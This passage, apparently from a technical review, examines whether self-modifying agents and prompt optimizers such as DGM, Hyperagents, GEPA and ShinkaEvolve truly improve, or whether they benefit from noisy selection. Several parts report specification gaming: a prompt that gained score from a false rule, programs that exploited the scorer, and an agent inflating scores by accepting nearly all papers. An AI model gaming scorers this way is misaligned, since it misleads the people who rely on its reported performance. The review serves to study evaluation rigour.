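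For example, three guessers each answer two yes-or-no questions at random. The probabilities that one guesser gets at most 0, 1 or 2 right are F(0) = 1/4, F(1) = 3/4 and F(2) = 1. Their cubes, 1/64, 27/64 and 1, are the same probabilities for the best of the three. The best guesser therefore gets exactly one question right with probability 26/64 and both with probability 37/64. The best score averages (26 + 2 × 37)/64 = 1.56 out of 2, or 78%, compared with 50% for each guesser alone.

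On a more realistic test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best one to average that high. A single guesser has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more out of 100 right, but the best of ten has a 25% chance.

Yauney and Mimno applied this threshold to six small language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 prompts with different worked examples. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. Such failures were less common in published results that involved fewer prompts or more questions. In one set of experiments with ten prompts per task, only 3.3% of the results above ordinary chance fell below the stricter threshold.

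This baseline serves a different purpose from unchanged copies of an agent, though the two are easily confused. Beating the best guesser shows that the model can do some of the task, but not that an edit improved the agent. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One evaluation has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best of ten unchanged copies averages about 86%. An edited agent that scores 85% is far above the guessing threshold of 57.5%, but no better than the best unchanged copy would typically score.

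The formula still works for copies of the agent if *p* is the agent's own accuracy instead of the guessing rate, but it then overstates the effect of luck on most real benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues also tried random strings on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Mistral 7B. The best of 160 strings averaged 47.3% over four seeds, while "Let's think step by step" averaged 38.3% and the random strings as a group averaged 37.8%. The scores of individual strings are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 questions, and the winning strings seem to have been scored on the same questions used to select them. If every string had an independent 37.8% chance on each question, the best of 160 would average about 54%. In practice the model tends to get the same easy questions right whichever string it is given, so luck would add less than that, but it could still account for the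 whole nine-point lead over "Let's think step by step".

### Textual gradients and wrong answers

Random strings remove everything a language model knows about writing prompts. A different control leaves that knowledge in and corrupts the feedback. Melcer and colleagues did this with textual gradients, a family of methods that borrow their name from the way neural networks learn. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. With textual gradients, a language model gives the directions in words:

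1. The model sees some questions, its answers and the correct answers, and describes how the answers should change.
2. It describes how the prompt should change to produce better answers.
3. It rewrites the prompt accordingly.

If these directions really worked like gradients, wrong answers in step 1 should send the prompt the wrong way.

All the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions. Web of Lies has puzzles about who is lying when people accuse and vouch for each other, and the truth is occasionally impossible to determine. Multistep Arithmetic uses made-up operators. Each run started from a one-line prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and revised it ten times, using three training questions each time.

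Melcer and colleagues varied what the editor saw:

- Correct answers.
- Wrong answers. For GPQA, they marked the next option along as correct. For Web of Lies they drew an answer at random, and for arithmetic they added a random whole number between −10 and 10.
- No answers. The editor saw the questions and the model's attempts, without anything to check them against.
- Only the prompt, with an instruction to reword it and keep its meaning.
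- Only the prompt, with an instruction to improve its quality and accuracy.

Each arm had naive and validated runs. In naive runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, good or bad. In validated runs, the editor wrote three prompts per round, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Only the validated runs are complete self-modification loops, because the naive runs have no selection rule. There were 30 naive runs per arm and 5 validated runs.

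The table gives p-values for the naive runs with textual gradients. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two arms were the same. The threshold is lower than the usual 0.05 to allow for several comparisons on each dataset.

| Question | Threshold | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are wrong answers worse than correct ones? | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
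| Are missing answers worse than correct ones? | 0.0125 | 0.95 | <0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Does rewording beat the original prompt? | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Does "improve" beat the original prompt? | 0.025 | <0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.002 |
| Do textual gradients beat "improve"? | 0.025 | 0.005 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Wrong answers caused no significant loss on any dataset. The same was true when the editor rewrote the prompt in a single step, without the gradient-like chain. Rewording brought no significant gain, so new wording alone didn't produce the improvements. A general request to improve the prompt was enough to help on GPQA and arithmetic.

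On Web of Lies, the p-value for "improve" was 0.9995. The test was one-sided, for improvement, so a value this close to 1 means that the prompts got worse. General advice can do harm, and a naive run has no selection rule to reject bad advice.

Feedback often helped more than general advice. Melcer and colleagues report a significant advantage for textual gradients over "improve" on Web of Lies and arithmetic. In their appendix, they also give a p-value of 0.005 for GPQA, which passes the significance threshold, although they don't count it among the significant results in the main text.

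Wrong feedback helps as much as correct feedback, possibly because the editor mostly writes general advice, as Melcer and colleagues think. It can fit such advice to the task by reading the questions and the model's attempts, even when the answer key is wrong. The team also trained for 100 revisions instead of ten, once with correct answers and once with wrong ones. The prompts didn't overfit the correct answers or fit the wrong ones, which is consistent with little question-specific information getting into the prompt.

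The Web of Lies results don't fit as well, because leaving out the answers hurt performance but replacing them with wrong ones didn't. Even a wrong answer may show the editor that the model's answer of "unknown" was probably a mistake, while without an answer the editor has no evidence of one. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

An edit can improve a prompt's score for the wrong reason. In one validated run on Web of Lies, a second language model, the critic, judged the solver's answers. The solver had answered "unknown" to every question in a batch, and the critic falsely claimed that one of the puzzles had a definite answer. The editor then added a section to the prompt saying that these puzzles always have definite answers. When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, this false section was the one that mattered. "Unknown" is rarely the right answer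 on this benchmark, so a solver that never gives it scores higher. A held-out test can't reveal this problem, because "unknown" is just as rare there.

### Five runs per arm

A non-significant result doesn't show that two arms are equal. With 30 runs in each arm, the 95% interval for the difference extends about half a standard deviation of same-method runs either way. Wrong answers could therefore do moderate harm without these tests detecting it.

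The validated comparisons are much weaker. With five runs on each side, the interval extends about one and a half standard deviations. Melcer and colleagues calculated the power of their tests, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the comparison of correct and wrong answers had a power of 0.79 in naive runs and 0.12 in validated ones, so a validated test would miss harm of that size 88% of the time.

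A permutation test reshuffles the scores between the two arms and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are only 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the real result has to be among the three most extreme to get a p-value below 0.0125. Melcer and colleagues ran so few validated trials because of the cost, and the whole study still used about $42,500 worth of tokens.

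The evidence is weakest for the arms that most resemble self-modifying agents. The naive results show fairly well that an editor can write a decent prompt from an incorrect answer key, but they provide little evidence about whether correct feedback helps when a selection rule is also used.

In one comparison on arithmetic, falsifying the validation answers as well as the training answers lowered the score (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). This is plausible, since selection needs correct answers even if the editor doesn't, but it is only a hint because the result barely met the threshold and was one of six such comparisons.

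The better evidence comes from a follow-up on Web of Lies with 40 naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of variants from one to five. Testing one new prompt per round and keeping it only if it scored higher was no better than always accepting it (p = 0.44), but choosing the best of five was (p = 0.0014). In this setting, selection helped mainly by giving the editor more tries, much as it did for the random separators.

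### Newer optimizers against blind proposals

More recent optimizers give the editing model more information. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of what the system did, along with written feedback, and revises one part of the prompt. GEPA keeps candidates that do best on particular validation examples, rather than building only on the prompt with the best average. With Qwen3 8B, it raised accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, from 42.3% to 62.3%. It also beat several other optimizers. These comparisons test whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than from the model's general knowledge or from selection.

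In at least one case, GEPA's gain came largely from formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) tested it with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a minimal prompt scored 85.2%. GEPA added 5.6 points, while manual prompt writing added 2.0, which wasn't significant. GEPA's winning prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to put multiple-choice letters in the expected notation. The feedback was useful because nobody could guess these marking conventions.

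GEPA can also create a new candidate by merging two existing prompts, without any new feedback. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) found that, with Qwen3-8B, revisions based on feedback gained about ten times as much per step as merges. With GPT-4.1 mini, merges slightly lowered the score on average. These results favour revising with feedback over merging, but the revising model also uses its general knowledge, so revisions without feedback might have done well too.

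*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested blind revisions directly. It used a search similar to GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B as both editor and solver, and varied the information given to the editor. In each of 20 rounds, the solver answered 20 training questions using the parent prompt, and the editor wrote five child prompts. In most arms, each child had to beat its parent on three questions, and the best child that did so received a full test on a separate calibration set. The final prompt was the one with the highest calibration score.

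The table shows the percentage-point gain over the starting prompt on held-out questions. It lists LiveBench-Math separately because its results were so different.

| What the editor saw | LiveBench-Math | Mean of the other four datasets | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | 33.7 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Balanced failures and successes | 28.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Randomly chosen examples | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
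| No examples | 12.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| No examples, and no three-question test | 6.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Showing the editor failures looks clearly best on the overall average, but the blind editor has the highest average when LiveBench-Math is excluded. The three-question test improved the blind editor's results by 3.1 points on average over sending its first proposal straight to calibration.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On HotpotQA, six of the nine strategies that Zhou and Cheng tried ended with the starting prompt unchanged, providing an accidental no-op control. The change in test score for these identical prompts ranged from −1.3 to 0.0 points, even though each score averaged three evaluations. The gap between the blind editor and the one with random examples, about a point, is no larger than this variation. Each strategy was also searched only once per dataset, and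 results could vary much more between searches.

The 33.7 points on LiveBench-Math are too many to be evaluation noise. Zhou and Cheng suggest that seeing failures led the editor to write better reasoning procedures. Another possibility is that the editor told the model to be brief after seeing answers that were scored as failures because they hit the 4,096-token limit. The failures-only arm also had an easier test. It tried each child on three questions that the parent had just got wrong, so one correct answer was usually enough to pass, and even an unchanged copy of the parent would sometimes have passed. This probably let more candidates through to calibration, which gives an arm more chances of a high score.

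A larger experiment compared methods that use only a prompt's overall score. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) gave each method 30 evaluations on ten tasks, with 30 seeds. The best prompts from independent sampling, their simplest baseline, averaged 57.3% across the tasks, compared with 56.8% for OPRO, 55.1% for a version of textual gradients, and 54.0% for PromptBreeder, which mutates and recombines prompts. With this little feedback, learning from earlier attempts didn't help the three established optimizers, and two of them did worse than independent sampling.

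Lin and colleagues' own method, ReElicit, did beat independent sampling, averaging 58.8%. A language model describes each prompt by a few numerical features, and a statistical model uses those features to select what to try next. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues replaced that selection with random points in the same feature space. This suggests that the scores of earlier prompts contain useful information, and that the older optimizers made poor use of it. All of these are in-loop scores, though, and independent sampling may produce more varied prompts than the other methods, which would make its best score benefit more from luck.

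The strongest result in favour of informed edits comes from chemistry. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) had a language model design molecules to bind to six proteins. They scored each molecule on simulated binding and how much it resembled a drug, with higher scores being better. The feedback included chemical properties, docking results and comparisons with known compounds. The average score was 9.91 with real feedback and 8.13 with independent sampling. It was 7.81 when they shuffled the feedback between molecules, and 8.17 when the model learned only whether each new molecule beat the previous best. Real feedback gave the highest score on all six proteins.

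Lee and colleagues also point out that shuffled feedback did worse than no feedback. That difference comes mostly from one protein, and shuffled feedback scored higher on three of the six. The runs also seem to vary a lot, since shuffling half of the feedback did less damage than shuffling a quarter on two of three proteins. Neither problem affects the main result, because the gap between real and shuffled feedback is so large.

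Melcer and colleagues found the opposite with wrong answers, perhaps because the tasks differ. General advice can improve an exam prompt even when the feedback is poor. A language model has no such general advice for binding to a particular protein, and the docking results contain information it couldn't have known. If wrong feedback is harmless in an experiment on agents, the experimenter should check whether the correct feedback contained anything the model didn't already know.

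## Sampled agent scaffolds against evolved ones

Some systems have a language model write the whole scaffold, not just the prompt, as a program. The program sets how many times to call the underlying model, what to ask in each call and how to combine the answers. These systems keep their earlier programs and build on them, which their developers call evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested whether evolution finds better scaffolds than asking a model to write programs from scratch and keeping the best one.

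### Two systems that evolve scaffolds

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one language model, the meta agent, program other agents. Their search, usually called ADAS after the paper, starts from an archive of hand-written agents. In each round, the meta agent reads the whole archive with its scores, describes a new idea, writes the code and revises it twice to make it more original. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to fix it. The new agent then joins the archive, whatever its score.

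Hu and colleagues argue that earlier designs act as stepping stones. On a set of visual puzzles, their best agent used a feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well at first. The meta agent reused its old ideas, but it might have done just as well without them.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a more selective search. It is more likely to pick parents with high scores and few children, and it gives the editor a few other programs as examples. The editor changes part of the parent, rewrites all of it, or combines it with another program. The search rejects children that are too similar to existing programs, and it learns which of several language models makes the most useful edits.

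For contest mathematics, ShinkaEvolve produced a scaffold that makes seven model calls per question. Three calls solve the problem in different styles, three check those solutions and one writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that the scaffold beat majority voting over repeated answers.

### Two ways to sample

Gideoni and colleagues compared these systems with two much simpler methods:

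- Independent sampling, the control already described. Here the language model writes each program from the task description alone.
- Sequential conditioned sampling. The model first writes a batch of independent programs. For the next batch, its prompt also includes a few programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. After several batches, the search can start again from nothing.

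In the mathematics experiments, for example, the sequential version had the model write 20 programs per batch and showed it three earlier programs with their scores. The model could see which of the three scored best, but no selection rule chose good parents.

Both baselines use the language model's general knowledge, so they test only the search procedure around it. If independent sampling performs as well as ShinkaEvolve, the archive and the choice of parents probably added little, but randomly generated code could still do far worse than either method.

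### Fifty sampled scaffolds

The scaffold experiment used AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions inside every scaffold, with at most ten calls per question. Each search scored its candidates on three passes through the 2024 questions. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

| Method | Models that wrote the scaffolds | Scaffold evaluations |
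|---|---|---|
| ADAS | GPT-4o | up to 90 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | about 60 |
| Independent sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 |

The winners from all three searches scored over 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Majority voting over five or ten answers dropped by only about 5 points and beat all three winners on the 2025 questions. It fits within the ten-call limit, so any of the searches could have found it.

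The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the 5 points that majority voting lost. Selection on noise can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take over 60 passes through the AIME 2025 questions. With three passes, the standard deviation is therefore about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its true accuracy, which is roughly the size of the extra drop.

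When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, all of them scored lower on the 2024 questions than they had during the search. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve on the first test disappeared. The probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would outscore the sampled one in a single run through the questions was 0.49, with a tie counted as half a win.

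The 0.49 comes from comparing one scaffold from each method, so it doesn't account for run-to-run variance and can't show that the methods are equally good on average. The scaffolds also came from different designer models, as the table shows, and ShinkaEvolve's was the one Lange and colleagues had already published. The comparison with majority voting has fewer of these problems because majority voting involves no search, so it wasn't selected for a score that might have been lucky.

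### Testing the best scaffolds twice

Running ten or more passes for every scaffold would take a lot of compute, so Gideoni and colleagues propose a two-stage evaluation, which they call a cascade. The first stage tests every scaffold a few times, and the second re-tests only the best, for example the top 20%, many more times. If 50 scaffolds get three passes each and the top ten then get ten more, that takes 250 passes, compared with 500 for testing all 50 ten times.

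They also changed the rule for picking the final winner, choosing the scaffold most likely to come first if every finalist ran once rather than the one with the highest average. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, at 20.8%, but loses nine times out of ten, so their rule picks the first. Someone who runs an agent many times might reasonably prefer the higher average.

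With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the 2025 questions and roughly matched majority voting with ten answers. Better selection improved the results more here than evolution had. But Gideoni and colleagues didn't give ADAS or ShinkaEvolve the same two-stage evaluation, which would probably have helped those methods too.

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested staged selection with evolutionary methods. They ran ShinkaEvolve and a similar system, AdaEvolve, for 80 proposals on four benchmarks, with three seeds each. In some runs, the search received no scores while it wrote scaffolds. The table gives the average test score over the four benchmarks.

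| Scores during the search | Choice of the final scaffold | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last working scaffold | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| None | Staged selection | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Every scaffold on all 300 questions | Highest score | 69.7 | 70.9 |

The staged selection tested all the scaffolds on a few questions, dropped the weaker scaffolds and tested the rest on more questions. This took less than a quarter of the evaluations needed to score every scaffold in full. For ShinkaEvolve, staged selection recovered most of the loss from blind search.

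Using scores during the search added another 2 points for ShinkaEvolve and 7 for AdaEvolve. Most of the 7 points came from HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark on which runs of the same method differed widely. AdaEvolve's average gain on the other three benchmarks was also about 2 points. Feedback probably helps the search, but a good final test can make up for much of its absence.

### Ignoring earlier designs

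El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the stepping-stone idea directly. They ran three versions of an ADAS-style search that differed only in what they showed the meta agent before it wrote each new agent: every earlier design, only the seven initial hand-written agents, or the seven best agents so far. The second version is independent sampling with the hand-written agents as worked examples.

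GPT-4o wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran inside them. Each search lasted 30 rounds, and the table gives test scores averaged over three searches.

| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Saw all earlier designs | Saw only the hand-written agents | Saw the seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
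| GPQA (science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta agent all its earlier designs, as ADAS does, gave lower scores on all four benchmarks than hiding them. Most of the difference in the average comes from mathematics, where the standard deviations between runs were 5 to 8 points, so the size of that difference is very uncertain, but nothing suggests that the full archive helped. A long list of mostly mediocre agents may have distracted GPT-4o, and a newer model might make better use of it.

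El and colleagues conclude that showing only the best earlier agents works better than ignoring earlier agents. It did on the scores used to select agents, averaging 60.3 against 60.0, but ignoring earlier agents was ahead by 0.7 points on the test questions. With three runs per method, neither difference is large enough to show which method is better. The agents designed without earlier examples also cost the least to run on average, so extra computation doesn't explain why they scored about as well.

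### Mathematical bounds and the search space

Gideoni and colleagues also tried nine mathematics problems from the paper on Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, AlphaEvolve. Each program outputs a construction, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, and a checker scores it exactly. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. An earlier workshop abstract, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported eight of nine for random sampling, but the current paper's count replaces that figure.

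These counts come from one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but its results can vary between runs. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The main comparison used plain prompts for every method.

On one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the search space mattered far more than the search method. The task is to choose a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. The standard version builds the function from four terms, and the programs look for the best coefficients. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier human result of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482,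 an improvement about twenty times as large as the first. They made the change before any search began, much as researchers had designed the search spaces in neural architecture search.

Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per problem for each method. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system AIDE on only two. Sequential conditioned sampling did so on six, which suggests that seeing earlier working programs helped there.

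### Did evolution have enough budget?

Independent sampling improves quickly at first and then slows down. If program quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 50 samples is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Evolution can keep improving for longer because each good program becomes a new starting point. Sampling could therefore do better in a short experiment even if evolution would do better in a long one.

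Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were normal or generous for the field. Lange and colleagues, for instance, spent about $12 on circle packing. The comparison is therefore fair to the published claims, but it doesn't show what would happen with much longer searches.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks with thousands of independent samples per task. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt also contained earlier programs, so they gave both sides the same number of tokens. They also removed programs that had exploited the scorer.

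Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and lost slightly in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that this problem allows a long series of small improvements, and that on the other tasks a fresh attempt usually does almost as well.

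On Gideoni and colleagues' own Heilbronn problem, independent sampling scored 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential conditioned sampling 0.0365, with higher being better. Building on earlier programs helped, but ShinkaEvolve's elaborate method of choosing parent programs wasn't necessary.

Even these budgets may have been too small for evolution, because the evolutionary methods were still improving at the end of the comparison. By then, doubling the number of independent samples improved their best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task. The number of runs can also change the ranking. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same group found that one evolutionary method came last of three on a data-transfer task with a single run, but first when each method kept the best of 40 runs.

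Evolution can work on a small budget. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared evolution with prompting alone for writing mobile network control programs, using 64 proposals per run and ten runs for each approach. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs.

A much simpler form of accumulation may be enough. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program so far and asked a model for many edits to it. With the same number of model calls, this beat repeated edits to the original program on circle packing. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

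Most of these tasks have exact or nearly exact scores, but AIME scores are noisy. An evolutionary search on AIME would often have built on a parent that scored well by chance, and more rounds wouldn't fix that. As in neural architecture search, the tie on AIME may be due to this noise rather than a poor search strategy.

### Huxley-Gödel selection against the best early edit

In one experiment on agent scaffolds, a longer search did perform better. It used a selection rule from the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a self-modifying coding agent. For each agent, the rule counts the test tasks that the agent and all its descendants solved (*s*) and failed (*f*). It then draws a random number from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution, whose mean is (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*), and chooses the agent with the highest draw to edit. Draws vary more for agents with few test results, so these agents are sometimes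 chosen despite a modest record.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran this rule on a simple coding scaffold with two models and two programming benchmarks. They compared it with the best of 96 early edits they had made to calibrate another method. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved, averaged over 12 runs. The intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations, assuming the runs are independent.

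| Model and benchmark | Held-out tasks | Starting scaffold | Best early edit | Huxley-Gödel selection | Lead over best early edit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 100 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 145 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.4 (−0.1 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 100 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 2.3 (0.2 to 4.4) |
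| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 145 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 1.5 (−0.8 to 3.8) |

The leads are small, between one and five held-out tasks, and only one of the four intervals excludes zero. The average lead of about 2 points is more convincing because its interval, from 0.7 to 3.6, excludes zero. But all 12 runs used the same held-out tasks, so this interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and a different set of 100 or 145 tasks could give a different result.

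The comparison also favoured Huxley-Gödel selection, which tried 144 or 176 edits and chose its winner on 64 or 48 tasks. Darzi and colleagues chose the best early edit from 96, using only 16 tasks with four evaluations each, which makes overfitting more likely. The longer search might therefore have won through better selection, even if building edits on top of each other added nothing.

Only half of the early edits changed the starting scaffold directly, while the rest changed a scaffold that already had one edit. A cleaner control would make 144 or 176 separate edits to the starting scaffold and choose among them using the same tasks as the Huxley-Gödel search.

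The editor's instructions in this experiment described the scaffold and asked for a change, but did not mention any failures. When the search took the first edit the model offered, the resulting agent scored on average within 0.6 points of the starting scaffold in all four settings. The gains came from selecting among edits that had very little effect on average.

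## The Darwin Gödel Machine and edits with no average effect

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites the scaffold of a coding agent. In its main run, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues released the logs of that run and five others. The logs list the failure that prompted each attempted edit and the tasks the edited agent then solved, so readers can check whether the edits fixed what they were meant to fix.

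### One attempt, step by step

DGM starts with a single agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views a file or overwrites it, but can't change just part of it. DGM then makes 80 attempts at a new agent, each in six steps:

1. Sample a parent from the archive. An agent with score *α* and *n* working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent at 20%. After nine working children, its weight is 0.05 and the two are about level.
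2. Pick something to fix. This is often a task drawn at random from those the parent failed. On SWE-bench it can also be a general goal, such as no longer submitting empty patches.
3. Diagnose the failure. OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's log of the failed task, along with the hidden tests, and proposes one improvement. The prompt tells it not to make the improvement specific to that task.
4. Implement the proposal. The parent gets it as a coding job and edits its own code, without seeing the failure.
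5. Test the child in stages. Every child gets 10 tasks. On SWE-bench, children that can still edit code get 50 more, and a child that then scores over 40% and ranks in the top two gets another 140.
6. Archive the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Selection therefore acts mostly through the first step. Weak agents stay in the archive but seldom become parents.

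The final agent was better than the first. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%. The final agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Selection used neither score, so luck during selection can't explain these gains. An agent from a separate run on Polyglot transferred less well. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the original model, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent.

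### What the ablations leave in

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with a part removed or changed. The table gives the best score each version reached.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
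| No archive: always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In all these versions, o1 proposes an improvement and a language model writes the code. The fixed-editor version changes which editor writes the code, and the other two change which agent gets edited. None of them uses random edits or unchanged copies, so the table can't show how much DGM's selection would have improved the agents with uninformed edits.

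The no-archive version keeps every working child whatever its score, so it is close to another control, random selection. It had the same diagnosis step as the full system, but 80 attempts gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Informed edits did very little here without selection, although the no-archive version also can't return to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

In this comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran only the full system more than once, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for either the fixed editor or the no-archive version.

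### The successor, Hyperagents

DGM's diagnosis step is fixed and written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which performs the task, with a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

Each version ran five times for 100 iterations on two jobs. One was predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and the other was writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks.

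| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted to each job by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

This experiment is better than DGM's because it uses repeated runs and held-out tasks, but it has the same gap, since a language model still writes every edit. The HyperAgents documentation lists the comparison modes in the released code, and none uses random edits. According to the documentation, the fixed-meta-agent mode tests an unchanged agent in every generation, which would be a no-op arm. This contradicts the paper's pseudocode, in which the starting meta agent's edits produce new agents that go into the archive.

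The paper-review scores also make the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so most of the rise to 0.710 could come from giving answers in the required format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues randomized one part of the loop, the choice of parent. Averaged over the two jobs, the score rose from 0.030 to 0.428 with random parents and to 0.532 with a rule much like DGM's. Random choice achieved about 80% of that rule's gain, and the difference between the two wasn't significant. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also compared parent selection with chance, using four pools of four agents. The best-scoring parent didn't have the children that improved most on average in any pool. The selection rules of three systems, including HyperAgents and GEPA, found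 the best parent less often than random choice on general tasks and more often on coding tasks. Four pools are too few for a firm conclusion, but an agent's score seems to be a poor guide to how well its children will do.

The best evidence that the editor matters comes from a transfer test on a new job, grading Olympiad mathematics. Each arm made 50 attempts with a meta agent that couldn't change. Starting from the same task agent, the original meta agent gained nothing, while one that had evolved on the other two jobs gained 0.620. Transferring only the evolved task agent gained 0.100.

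This test varies the editor and keeps the starting point, selection rule and number of attempts the same. But the starting task agent again scored zero because of its format, so much of the advantage could come from a tendency to fix output formats. An evolved meta agent can also make more model calls per attempt, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues didn't match compute. When both meta agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started with the original one reached 0.610 and runs that started with the transferred one reached 0.640, which is not a significant difference.

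### Does an edit fix the failure that prompted it?

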